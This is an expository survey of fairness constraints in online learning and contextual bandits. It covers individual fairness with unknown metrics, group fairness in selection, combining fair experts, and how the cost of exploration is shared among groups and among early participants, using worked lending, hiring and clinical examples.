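A regulator may recognise an unfair pair of decisions without being able to write down a formula for fairness. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that relies on this ability. In each round, k applicants arrive, each with d features, and a bank lends to one of them. The expected profit is an unknown linear function of the features. An overseer sees the bank's probability of lending to each applicant and identifies every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, without saying by how much.

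The algorithm isn't told the distance, but Gillen and colleagues assume it is a *Mahalanobis distance*. This multiplies the features by a fixed matrix and then takes the ordinary straight-line distance, so it can weight some features heavily and ignore others. The distance need not reflect what is profitable. A college that wants to make up for past discrimination could use a distance that leaves out race, age and gender, even if those traits help predict grades.

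Each round has five steps:

1. Guess the distance between every two applicants, with a separate estimator for each pair of places in the queue.
2. Fit the profit function to past loans and compute an upper confidence bound on each applicant's expected profit.
3. Find the lending probabilities that maximise the expected upper bound, provided that no two probabilities differ by more than the guessed distance.
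4. Draw an applicant with these probabilities, record the profit and read the overseer's list.
5. For each pair on the list, tell the estimator that its guess was too large. For each pair off the list whose probabilities differ by exactly the guessed distance, tell it that the guess was not too large. Leave the other estimators as they were.

The square of a Mahalanobis distance is a linear function of d² unknown numbers. An existing search method can learn such a function by being told only whether each guess is too large, and it makes an error bigger than ε only about d² ln(d/ε) times. The algorithm can violate the condition by more than ε only when one of its guesses is too large by more than ε, and the overseer then flags the pair. The limit on errors therefore also limits the number of such violations.

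The limit on the estimator's errors also limits the regret against the best fair policy, which is chosen with knowledge of both the profit function and the distance. Wrong guesses add little regret unless they restrict the bank's choice. If the guesses that do restrict it are accurate to within ε, they add at most about k³ε to the regret in that round. If one of them is further off, the round may add much more regret, but it also counts as one of the limited number of errors the estimator can make.

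With ε set near 1/(k³T), regret grows in proportion to d√T, ignoring logarithms, while the number of violations larger than ε grows only with ln T. Violations smaller than ε may continue indefinitely. For ten applicants with five features each and ε = 0.01, the bound allows about 15,500 violating pairs, ignoring constant factors. Each round has 45 pairs, so every pair could be in violation for the first 345 rounds without exceeding the bound.

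### One complaint and no formula

Checking all 45 pairs in every round is demanding for an overseer, and a real one may not judge similarity by a Mahalanobis distance. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) drop both requirements in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*. Their auditor reports one unfair pair per round, if there is one, and ignores gaps below a set tolerance. The auditor may use any symmetric measure of similarity and may change it from round to round. However, the bank needs full feedback, including whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

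Their method turns each complaint into training data. If the auditor objects that the bank treated Ana much better than Ben, the algorithm adds C invented copies of Ana who default and C invented copies of Ben who repay, then trains any ordinary online classifier on the enlarged data. This lowers Ana's chance of a loan and raises Ben's without using a distance between them. C must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where ε is the difference between the auditor's tolerance and the stricter one that the benchmark policy must meet. With k = 10 applicants and ε = 0.1, C must be at least 110, so one complaint adds at least 220 invented borrowers to the ten real ones.

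If the classifier chooses among N candidate rules by a standard weighting method, Bechavod and colleagues bound both its regret against the most accurate fair policy and its number of unfair rounds by (C + k)√(T ln N). With a thousand candidate rules, this bound is smaller than the total number of rounds only after about 100,000 rounds. Without an assumed form for the distance, the bound on violations therefore grows as √T instead of ln T.

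The bound on unfair rounds also assumes that, over the rounds without a complaint, the algorithm is no more accurate overall than the best fair policy. Otherwise its gains in those rounds could offset the penalties for being unfair in others. This assumption appears in a 2022 revision that corrects an error in the original proof. Bechavod and colleagues expect it to hold roughly when the rounds resemble one another, and the regret bound does not depend on it. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) adds efficient algorithms for full information and for partial information, which is closer to a lender's position.

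### Consistency with earlier decisions

Both of these methods compare only people who arrive in the same round. Gillen and colleagues chose this because comparisons across rounds would tie the bank to decisions it made before it had learned anything. Gupta and Kamble analyze what happens when the bank must be consistent over time. In their model the decision is an amount, such as a fraction of the largest possible loan, so similar applicants must get similar amounts.

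Suppose the bank enters a new market, sees only each applicant's age, and does not know whether the young default more or less often than the old. Its first applicant is 18 and gets a loan. Under *fairness across time*, every later 18-year-old must get a loan of the same size. If that size was wrong, the bank must repeat the mistake forever, and its regret grows in proportion to T. This happens only because the bank has to learn the default rates. If it knew them from the start, it would lose nothing in the long run by following the constraint.

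*Fairness in hindsight* keeps only half of the condition. An applicant must get at least as much as earlier applicants did, less an allowance for the distance between them:

x_t ≥ x_s − K × d(c_t, c_s) for every earlier round s

Here x is the amount, c is the applicant's context and K corresponds to L. Treatment may become more generous over time but never less generous. Gupta and Kamble compare this rule with legal precedent and with customers who judge a price by what the shop charged before.

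Their algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, lends everyone the same small amount ε until the data make one model of default at least T times as likely as every other model. It then switches to the best rule that satisfies the condition and still lends everyone at least ε. Small loans teach the bank little, since hardly anyone defaults on them. If the information from a loan of size x shrinks like x^M, the right ε is T^(−1/(M+1)), and regret against the best similarity-fair rule is of order T^(M/(M+1)) ln T. With M = 1 and T = 10,000 applicants, everyone's first loan is 1 per cent of the largest possible.

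Gupta and Kamble prove that no algorithm that satisfies fairness in hindsight can improve on this growth in general. In the example behind their proof, a lender without the constraint would learn everything from one full-sized loan. The rule also protects only later applicants from being treated worse than similar earlier ones. An 18-year-old who applied in the first week keeps a loan of 1 per cent of the full size, while an identical applicant a year later may get a hundred times as much.

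### One rule for everyone who could apply

If only one applicant arrives per round, a condition that compares people in the same round has no effect. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, therefore apply the condition of Dwork and colleagues to the whole policy. In every round, the probabilities must satisfy it for every pair of possible applicants. The two arms are approving and refusing, and the mean reward of each is an unknown linear function of the applicant's d features. The distance between applicants is known in advance. The policy may still change between rounds, so Ana's chance of approval can be different next week.

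Under this condition the bank can no longer switch from refusal to approval at a cutoff. Suppose the expected profit from approving an applicant is the total score minus 1, and applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of scores. A formula from Xue and colleagues for symmetrical cases like this gives the best fair policy, which approves an applicant with probability ½ + L × (total − 1), limited to between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows the profit the bank loses compared with a strict cutoff.

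| L | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Applicants who face a random draw | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 44% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.2% |
| no limit | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At L = 0 the bank must treat everyone alike. With L = 2 it decides 44 per cent of applications by lottery but loses only 5.5 per cent of its profit, because it roughly breaks even on these applicants. The width of the band of applicants subject to the lottery is proportional to 1/L, and so is the profit at stake per applicant, so the loss shrinks like 1/L². Xue and colleagues prove that this scaling holds in general once L is large enough.

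Like the loss from a quota, this loss is permanent, and the regret against the best fair policy comes on top of it.

The chance of ½ at the cutoff comes from the symmetry of the example. Suppose there is only one score, and let a and b be the densities of applicants just above and just below the cutoff. The chance at the cutoff that minimises the total loss on both sides is √a / (√a + √b). If four times as many people score just above the cutoff as just below it, this chance is two thirds. The best fair policy therefore depends on who applies as well as on how profitable they are, while the profit-maximising cutoff depends only on profit.

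With several features, the cutoff becomes a line or a surface, and the best chance can vary along it. Xue and colleagues prove that the bank only has to choose the chances along the cutoff. Given those chances, everyone on the profitable side gets the highest chance the condition allows, and everyone on the other side gets the lowest.

### Two algorithms and their regret

The simpler of their two algorithms is greedy:

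1. For an opening phase of order √T rounds, up to logarithms, approve everyone with probability ½.
2. Estimate the reward function of each arm by regularised least squares.
3. Find the probabilities for all past applicants that would have earned the most under these estimates while meeting the condition, and extend them to everyone who could apply.
4. Follow this policy until the number of rounds has doubled, then return to step 2.

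The fairness condition keeps this greedy rule from locking in an early mistake, because the bank still chooses by lottery near the cutoff and so continues to gather data on both arms.

That protection fails if nobody scores near the cutoff, as can happen when the features are categories. For such cases Xue and colleagues give a second algorithm, based on upper confidence bounds. They shape the confidence sets so that the most favourable reward functions always lie at a corner, which means each update requires solving only 4(d + 1)² optimisation problems for d features, or 64 for three. Unlike the greedy algorithm, this one requires the noise level and a limit on the size of the coefficients as inputs. Both algorithms satisfy the condition exactly in every round, including the opening phase.

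Their regret against the best fair policy is of order √T for up to three features. From four features on it is of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1))

ignoring logarithms in both cases. The √T is the usual price of learning a linear reward. The other term is T^(2/3) for four features and T^0.9 for eleven. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, these come to about 460 and 4,000, compared with 100 for √T.

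Xue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm satisfying the condition can do better when L is below 1 and the distance adds up the differences in each feature, as in the loan example. Their proof keeps the rewards fixed and changes only the distribution of applicants. It divides the cutoff surface into many small patches and moves a little of the population across it in each patch, which changes the optimal chance of approval there. An algorithm has to learn the right chance in every patch, but there are so many patches that it gets too few applicants in each. A lender without the condition could ignore these shifts, because they never change which applicants are profitable.

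The experiments cover only the greedy algorithm. In simulations with one to four features and L = 0.5, its regret as a share of the best fair policy's reward fell steadily as the runs grew from 1,024 to 32,768 rounds. Total regret grew roughly like √T even with four features. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of their designs, in which the best chance is ½ everywhere on the cutoff surface, so there is little to learn. In a four-feature case they built so that the best chance varied along the surface, regret grew like T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

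They also ran the algorithm on two real datasets, predicting whether people in a census earned more than $50,000 and whether people in the second dataset had jobs. Over 32,768 rounds, raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased accuracy from 74.3 to 76.8 per cent on the first and from 54.0 to 57.5 per cent on the second. Both tests reduced the records to three features, so they cannot show the slower learning that begins at four. The distance between people came from a statistical summary of columns such as age, education and, in the job data, previous salary. Nobody had judged that people close together on this summary deserve similar treatment, so the tests measure the accuracy lost by requiring a smooth policy more than the accuracy lost by requiring a fair one.

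### Equal chances, different outcomes

A lottery can treat like cases differently. If two applicants have exactly Ana's scores and the bank uses L = 2, each has a 0.54 chance of approval, and the bank approves one and refuses the other 49.7 per cent of the time. A strict cutoff would always give them the same decision. Under the lottery, the refused applicant can see someone with an identical file get the loan, which a requirement to treat similar people similarly seems to forbid.

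Xue and colleagues reply that their condition applies before the draw, so similar people get similar chances even if their results differ. The example supports this view, since the cutoff gives Ana everything and Ben nothing because of a difference of 0.04, while the lottery gives them nearly the same prospects. The reply is most convincing near the cutoff, where the bank has little reason to prefer either of them. It would not satisfy somebody who thinks identical files should lead to identical decisions, and a lottery between loan applicants also raises legal doubts.

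Xue and colleagues' algorithms make a separate draw for each person, but the fairness condition limits only the probabilities. To give similar applicants the same answer more often, the bank could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 each morning and approve everybody whose chance of approval exceeds it. Two identical applicants on the same day would then always get the same answer, and Ana and Ben would get different ones only 8 per cent of the time. Applicants on different days could still get different answers, and a high number would make the bank refuse many people at once. Where the decision is an amount, as in Gupta and Kamble's model, the bank can avoid random draws by giving similar applicants loans of similar size.

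## Fairness between groups

A bank can treat similar applicants similarly and still lend very little in one district, if most people there score below its cutoff. *Group fairness* would reveal this disparity, because it compares a statistic such as the selection rate or the error rate between groups. The appropriate statistic depends on whether the groups consist of arms or of the people the algorithm serves. When a firm hires, the candidates are arms that compete to be selected. Patients at a clinic are instead the people served, and they want treatments that work, but some groups may be subject to more exploration than others.

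### Choosing arms from different groups

*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender who funds one of four applicants each round: a young woman, a young man, an older woman or an older man. Each type of applicant is an arm with its own linear function from the applicant's details to the reward. Under *equal group probability*, women and men have the same chance of selection. Under *proportional parity*, a group's chance is proportional to its number of arms. With eight arms for women and two for men, women would get half the loans under equal group probability and 80 per cent under proportional parity.

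The lender could achieve equal group probability by tossing a coin to choose between women and men, then running UCB within the chosen group. Its regret against the best applicant in each round would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the best woman were always worth 0.1 more than the best man, the lender would lose an average of 0.05 per round by choosing a man half the time.

Schumann and colleagues argue that this regret is misleading if the recorded rewards are biased. In their example, a lender sees a down payment at once but learns about final repayment only years later, and down payments understate how reliable the men are. In their model, the recorded reward of every arm in the disadvantaged group is its true reward plus a bias that depends on the applicant's details. They measure regret in true rewards and assume that both groups have the same average true reward,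 so any difference between the groups' recorded averages counts as bias.

Their algorithm, GroupFairTopInterval, corrects for that difference:

1. In round t, choose an arm at random with probability 1/t^(1/3).
2. Otherwise, estimate each arm's reward from its own records, and each group's reward from the pooled records of its arms.
3. For each arm in the disadvantaged group, subtract that group's estimate and add the other group's.
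4. Add a margin for uncertainty and choose the arm with the highest total.

If women with certain details make an average down payment of $2,000 and men with the same details average $1,400, the algorithm adds $600 to its estimate for each such man. Its true regret is at most on the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The random choices in step 1 alone take up about 700 of the first 10,000 rounds.

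The theorem bounds regret, but the evidence for parity comes from experiments. In simulations where half of the ten arms belonged to the disadvantaged group, the algorithm chose that group about half the time after exploring. UCB and the chained intervals of Joseph and colleagues chose the group less often as the bias grew. Even if men and women had equal average rewards, the best applicant would be a man more than half the time if men's rewards varied more.

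Schumann and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a survey of family incomes in the Philippines, where households headed by women often earn more. They treated households headed by men as the disadvantaged group and income as the reward. The algorithm chose households headed by men nearly half the time, with a small loss of recorded income. The survey contains no unbiased reward, so they could not calculate the true regret. They attribute the income gap to the many women who work abroad, which would make it a real difference rather than an error in the records. They present the test only as an illustration, but it shows how much the method relies on the assumption that the groups have equal averages.

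### Ranking candidates within their own group

In *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022) compare candidates only with others from the same group. Their example is a university choosing between researchers in different disciplines, whose citation counts are not comparable. A candidate's *relative rank* is the proportion of the group whose expected reward is no higher than the candidate's own. A policy is *group meritocratic fair* if it always selects the candidate with the highest relative rank.

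Suppose one graduate and one career changer apply to the firm each day. Graduates' chances of proving suitable are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, and career changers' from 0.5 to 0.9, so the averages are still 0.8 and 0.7. A graduate with a chance of 0.76 ranks above 40 per cent of graduates. A career changer with a chance of 0.74 ranks above 60 per cent of career changers, so the firm selects the career changer.

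If expected rewards vary continuously, relative ranks within each group are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the K groups are also independent, each has the candidate with the highest relative rank with probability 1/K. A firm that selects this candidate is therefore equally likely to select from each group, without a quota.

The *fair regret* is the sum over rounds of the relative rank of the fair policy's choice minus that of the algorithm's choice. With two groups, the fair policy's choice has an average rank of 2/3 and a random choice has 1/2, so choosing at random adds an average of 1/6 to the fair regret each round. A firm that maximises reward would do equally badly if every graduate were better than every career changer, because it would always select the graduate, whose average rank is also 1/2.

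Relative ranks depend on the reward function and on the distribution of rewards in each group, both of which the firm must learn. Grazzi and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-Greedy, uses different data for each:

1. Divide the past rounds into an earlier half and a later half.
2. Estimate the reward function by regularised least squares from the candidates selected in the earlier half, and add a little random noise to the estimate.
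3. Use this function to score today's candidates and everyone who applied in the later half, selected or not.
4. For each of today's candidates, calculate the proportion of later applicants from the same group who scored no higher. Select the candidate with the highest proportion, breaking ties at random.

Fair-Greedy needs no exploration phase or confidence intervals because it keeps selecting from every group. Averaged over all histories, each of the K groups has exactly a 1/K chance of selection from the first round, though the chance may differ in a particular run. With d features and T rounds, fair regret is at most of order K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithms. The K³ term covers the early rounds, before the algorithm reliably gives every group at least a 1/(2K) chance.

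The proof assumes that candidates from different groups are independent. This assumption would fail if, for example, a factory closure brought strong applicants from several groups in the same week. Grazzi and colleagues expect that an algorithm for such cases might need confidence intervals.

They tested a version of the algorithm on US census data, drawing ten people at random in each round from the six largest ethnic groups, so a round could include several people from one group and none from another. The reward was a linear estimate of income, which matches the algorithm's assumption that rewards are linear. Fair-Greedy had the lowest fair regret of the four algorithms they compared, and less reward regret than random choice. It selected about the same percentage of applicants from each group, whereas the greedy rule and a linear version of UCB selected smaller percentages from four of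 the six. For this version, the bound on fair regret gets looser as the smallest group gets rarer, because the algorithm needs enough members of a group to rank anyone within it.

### When parity and merit conflict

A firm that prefers the career changer at 0.74 to the graduate at 0.76 breaks the meritocratic rule of Joseph and colleagues. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the two pools' records differ. The table gives the average chance that the firm's choice proves suitable under two explanations of the 0.1 gap. In the first, the records are accurate. In the second, the pools are equally good, but interviewers mark every career changer down by 0.1.

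| Rule | Career changers' share | If the records are accurate | If interviewers are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded chance | 28% | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Highest rank in own pool | 50% | 0.817 | 0.867 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.750 | 0.800 |

Ranking candidates within their pools loses about 11 suitable candidates per 1,000 interviews if the records are accurate, and gains about 10 if the interviewers are biased. The records would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm could tell from them whether the interviewers are biased. Schumann and colleagues suggest using a later and less biased measure, such as a year-end review of job performance, but a firm can review only the people it hired.

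The harder case is a gap that is real but unjust. Grazzi and colleagues mention groups that have acquired fewer skills because they had less financial support. A defender of merit can object that parity makes the employer bear the burden of an injustice it didn't cause and denies a better-qualified candidate a job. A defender of parity can answer that the disadvantaged candidates didn't cause the injustice either, and that hiring on current skill prolongs it.

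Parity alone also allows bad selection within a group, as the coin toss in the table shows. Grazzi and colleagues object that random selection is unfair to candidates who worked for their credentials. Their rule avoids this because it always ranks a stronger candidate above a weaker one from the same group.

The law may determine whether some employers can rank applicants within groups. Zhou et al. note that the US Supreme Court's 1978 *Bakke* decision allowed universities to consider race as one factor among several in admissions, and that California's Proposition 209 later barred state institutions from considering it in employment, contracting or education. A California state university that ranked applicants within ethnic groups would be using ethnicity directly.

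### Equal results for the people served

When the groups consist of users or patients, the natural statistic is how well the algorithm serves them. *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (2020) requires the expected average reward to be the same for protected and unprotected users. Its algorithm, Fair-LinUCB, is a version of UCB that tracks the gap between the two groups' average rewards so far. It uses the sign of the gap to identify which group is behind and corrects for the gap, since arms may contribute to it to different degrees.

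Ordinary learning can create reward gaps between groups. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) tests policies learned from logged decisions. On one income dataset, a random policy earned average rewards of 0.498 and 0.501 for the two sexes. Optimising the policy without a fairness constraint raised these to 0.902 and 0.737, so the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.165. On the same data, the gap by race grew from 0.002 to 0.084.

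Both sexes gained a great deal from the optimisation. A problem with equal reward as a goal is that an algorithm could achieve it by reducing the higher figure to 0.737, which would help nobody.

### Combining fair predictors

Another approach starts with fair predictors and tries to combine them without losing that fairness. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem under full feedback. In each round, a bank follows one of several predictors, known as experts, and its regret is measured against the best single expert.

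A common standard for such predictions is *equalised odds*, which requires every group to have the same rate of false negatives (here, refusals of people who would have repaid) and the same rate of false positives (here, loans to people who default). If every expert meets this standard and applicants are independent draws from one distribution, the bank only has to identify the best expert and follow it. Blum and colleagues prove that this approach no longer works when the pattern of repayment can change.

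One example has two experts that both meet equalised odds. One refuses everybody, and the other is wrong about slightly more than a quarter of people, whatever their group or outcome. For instance, half the applicants might live in a town and half in the country, with repayment changing halfway through the run.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Town applicants who would repay | none | all |
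| Country applicants who would repay | half | half |
| Errors if the bank refuses everybody | 25% | 75% |
| Errors with the other expert | just over 25% | just over 25% |

In the first half, the expert that refuses everybody is slightly more accurate. An algorithm with low regret must follow it in case the pattern lasts, so it refuses nearly all the country's good applicants, those who would have repaid. In the second half it must switch experts, and it then refuses about a quarter of the good applicants from both places. All the town's good applicants arrive after the switch, so the town's false-negative rate is about 25 per cent. Half of the country's arrive before it, so the country's rate is about 62.5 per cent. Over the whole run the two groups are the same size and equally likely to repay, and they differ only in when their good applicants arrive.

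This proof covers algorithms that ignore which group an applicant belongs to. Using that information does not solve the problem in general. Blum and colleagues show this in a second proof, which assumes that one group is a minority and that an adversary can react to the algorithm's choices. The adversary sends good minority applicants only when the algorithm is almost certain to refuse them. If the minority makes up a fifth of applicants, the gap in false-negative rates can reach about 36 percentage points in the worst case. Blum and colleagues leave open whether fairness is possible when the groups are balanced.

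A different standard, *equalised error rates*, can survive the combination. It counts all errors together, whatever their type, and requires the same rate in every group. Blum and colleagues run a separate copy of a method called multiplicative weights for each group:

1. Give each expert a weight of 1 in every group.
2. When a person arrives, follow an expert with a probability proportional to its weight in that person's group.
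3. Multiply the weight of each expert that was wrong by 1 − η, in that group only. With η = 0.1, ten errors reduce a weight to 0.35.

The proof relies on the error rate of multiplicative weights being neither much higher nor much lower than that of the best single expert. Each expert has the same error rate in both groups, so the best expert does too, and the algorithm's error rate in each group stays close to the best expert's.

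Each group needs its own copy of the algorithm. Suppose both groups share one copy with two experts, exactly one of whom is right about each applicant. Country applicants arrive in the first quarter, when expert 1 is always right, and the algorithm soon learns to follow expert 1. Town applicants arrive in the second quarter, when expert 2 is always right, and the algorithm errs until the two experts have made equally many errors. The same pattern repeats with the experts' roles reversed, as country applicants arrive in the third quarter, when expert 2 is still right, and town applicants in the fourth, when expert 1 is right again. Each expert is wrong about half of each group, but the algorithm makes almost no errors about country applicants and is wrong about almost all town applicants.

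An algorithm that quickly switches to whichever expert is currently best can also be unfair, even when each group has its own copy. It predicts much better for a group whose outcomes rarely change than for one whose outcomes are unpredictable. Multiplicative weights avoids this by adapting more slowly, so the group with predictable outcomes gets worse predictions and the other group's predictions don't improve.

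Equalised error rates are a better fairness criterion for speech recognition, where all errors matter about equally, than for college admissions. Blum and colleagues give the example of two groups, each with half its applicants qualified. A racist official who admits all of one group and none of the other has an error rate of 50 per cent for both groups.

Running a separate learner for each group also becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of learners. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) addresses people who belong to several groups at once.

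### Who bears the cost of exploration

Sharing data between groups normally speeds up learning, but it can harm a minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an app that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 per cent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 per cent can reach only the bottom bridge and the rest can use either, so the app can choose the bridge for only one driver in 400.

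UCB sends these drivers over the bridge it has less data on, which is the bottom bridge when the data include everyone and the top bridge when they include only the minority. If the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's regret stays below a constant when the algorithm serves the minority alone, but grows like √T when it serves everyone. If the bottom bridge is better, serving the majority as well lowers the minority's regret.

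No algorithm can get the better result in both cases. The bridges differ by only 1/√T, which is too little to detect reliably in T rounds, so any algorithm has minority regret of order √T in at least one case. The actual loss is small, because among a million drivers only 2,500 have a choice and each can lose at most 0.001, for a total of at most 2.5. Still, the example shows that more data can leave a group worse off even though one policy is best for everybody.

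Raghavan and colleagues also find that the harm nearly disappears under a greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in batches, provided the contexts include enough random variation. This variation provides the needed exploration, so the algorithm's minority regret matches that of any algorithm, trained on either population, up to logarithmic factors.

In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) call the bridge example somewhat pathological because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the run gets longer. They argue that if the differences are fixed and the run is long enough, no group loses from another's presence. But the gains from sharing data can still go entirely to one group.

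Their main example translates easily to a clinic. Younger and older patients arrive equally often, and both can take a shared drug with a mean benefit of 0. Younger patients can instead take a drug with a mean benefit of 0.5, and older patients one with 0.7. The clinic doesn't know these figures and must try the shared drug often enough to rule it out. If benefits have a variance of 1, this takes about 2 ln T / gap² tries, which is 8 ln T for the younger patients and 4.1 ln T for the older ones. If the groups pool their data, 8 ln T tries are enough for both.

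Each try of the shared drug adds 0.5 to the younger patients' regret or 0.7 to the older patients' regret, so the policy with the lowest total regret gives all the tries to the younger patients. UCB does this without any information about the groups. The drug's upper bound rises slowly while nobody takes it. When it passes 0.5, the next younger patient gets the drug and the bound falls again, so it almost never reaches the 0.7 needed for an older patient to get it. The younger patients have as much regret as they would have had alone, and the older patients have almost none.

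Baek and Farias prove that whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible total regret leaves that group with no gain from sharing data. There is no conflict if the shared drug is the best one for younger patients, because they take it anyway and older patients learn from their results.

To divide the exploration fairly, Baek and Farias use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the groups' gains compared with learning alone. John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

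- No group could gain more without another gaining less.
- Groups in identical positions gain equally.
- Changing the units of one group's reward does not change the outcome.
- Removing options that the groups did not choose does not change the outcome.

The table applies it to the clinic and adds the division that minimises the regret of the worse-off group. All figures are multiples of ln T.

| Policy | Younger patients' regret | Older patients' regret | Total |
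|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Lowest regret for the worse-off group | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Their algorithm, PF-UCB, uses its current estimates to calculate each group's fair share of the tries. When a patient arrives, it assigns an available arm that has the highest upper bound for some group and that the patient's group has tried less than its share. If there is no such arm, it assigns the one with the best average so far. In a simulation of this example over 3,000 rounds, total regret was 4.7 per cent higher than under UCB.

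Baek and Farias measure what fraction of the total gain from sharing data is lost under the Nash solution. In random problems, the median was 7 per cent with three groups and 1.5 per cent with fifty. In problems they designed to be lopsided, it rose from 33 to 52 per cent.

Baek and Farias also examined warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. The data cover about 5,700 patients from nine countries and include the dose that doctors eventually found for each. They grouped patients by race and by age. The Nash solution balanced the reductions in regret between groups and increased total regret slightly. They calculated these outcomes from their theory for long runs, so the study doesn't show how a real trial of limited length would divide regret between groups.

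Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, minimise the regret of the worst-off group and give guarantees for runs of any length. Every group chooses an arm in each round and sees all the results. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, first tries every arm a minimum number of times and then repeats three steps:

1. For each group, find the arms that could still be its best, judging by their confidence intervals.
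2. Calculate how often each group should try these arms, so that the least explored arm gets as many tries as possible while no group's estimated loss per round exceeds a common limit. The limit shrinks as data accumulate.
3. Let each group try the arms at those rates and play the arm with its best average the rest of the time.

The worst-off group's regret is within a factor of order (ln T)² of the best possible, whichever arms the groups have in common. If G groups share all K arms, this regret falls from order √(KT) to √(KT/G), so 100 groups reduce it tenfold. Partial overlap helps much less. If about N groups share each arm, and the same holds within every subset of arms, regret is of order T^(2/3)/N^(1/3) once N exceeds roughly √T. With 10,000 rounds and constants left out, regret is 100 when 100 groups share each arm, the same as √T, and halving it takes 800 groups. Under partial overlap,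 groups have different best arms, so a group may have to help explore arms that are poor for its own members.

Protecting the worst-off group can leave another group worse off than if it had learned alone. Suppose the younger patients' own drug had a mean benefit of only 0.2. Ruling out the shared drug would take 50 ln T tries, and equalising regret would give each group a regret of 7.8 ln T. The older patients could have learned alone with a regret of 2.9 ln T, so they would have good reason not to share their data. Nash bargaining prevents this because it requires every group to gain from sharing.

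### Several criteria at once

Regulators may want to satisfy several of these standards at once. In Zhou et al.'s example of political advertising, a platform must give parties equal opportunity, which could mean equal spending, equal reach or an equal number of shares. The target could be the same for every party or depend on each party's past share of the vote.

One model represents advertisements and fairness criteria as points in a graph. A link from an advertisement to a criterion means that showing the advertisement changes how far the criterion is from its target. A link between two advertisements means that showing one also reveals what the other would have earned. The reward is the income minus a penalty for each criterion. For example, an advertisement for a large party might earn 10 but carry penalties of 6 because the party has already had more than its share. An advertisement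 for a small party that earns 7 with penalties of 1 would then be the better choice. The platform knows the links at the start of each round but has to learn the income and the penalties.

Zhou et al. define regret against two benchmarks. *Weak regret* compares the platform's reward with that of the best single action repeated in every round. This benchmark is easy to match here, because a platform that always shows the same party's advertisements cannot give every party its share. *Dynamic regret* compares the platform's reward with that of the best action in each round, which can alternate between parties as the penalties change.

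## Protecting the people who arrive early

Nash bargaining can divide the burden of exploration between younger and older patients, but within each group the patients who enrol first still bear most of it. Average regret does not reflect this, because a later patient's gain can offset an early patient's loss. Since 2022, several researchers have therefore treated each round as a separate person and scored algorithms by an average that gives more weight to those who fare worst.

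### Averages that give more weight to the worst rounds

The *ex-ante reward* of round t, written m_t, is patient t's expected reward before the trial begins. It averages over the algorithm's random choices and earlier patients' possible results. If a trial picks the first patient's drug uniformly at random from three with recovery rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, that patient's ex-ante reward is 0.6, even if the draw then assigns the worst drug.

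The *p-mean* combines the ex-ante rewards of all T rounds into one number:

M_p = ((m_1^p + m_2^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

The *p-mean regret* is the best arm's mean minus M_p. At p = 1 it is the average regret against the best arm. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, the p-mean is by convention the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product of the rewards. This is Nash welfare applied to patients instead of arms, and the regret based on it is called *Nash regret*. As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the lowest ex-ante reward of any patient.

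Suppose a tenth of the patients have an ex-ante reward of 0.02 and the rest have 0.8, which is the best drug's mean.

| p | Average | p-mean | Regret against the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 0.722 | 0.078 |
| 0 | geometric | 0.553 | 0.247 |
| −1 | harmonic | 0.163 | 0.637 |
| −10 | close to the minimum | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.020 | 0.780 |

By the arithmetic mean the trial loses a tenth of what it could have achieved, and by the harmonic mean four-fifths.

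The measure is very sensitive to rewards near zero but only mildly sensitive to rewards that are merely low. Suppose a trial with 9,000 patients picks one of the three drugs at random for each of the first 900 and then gives the rest the best one. The first 900 patients have an ex-ante reward of 0.6 and the others 0.8. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 0.780, 0.777 and 0.774, and even at p = −10 the p-mean is 0.725.

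### Why UCB fails this test

In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) introduced Nash regret with clinical trials in mind. They chose the geometric mean of patients' expected rewards because it rises when a well-off patient gives up a little reward to a worse-off one, unless the worse-off patient gains proportionally less than the other loses. Doubling one patient's chance of recovery exactly offsets halving another's.

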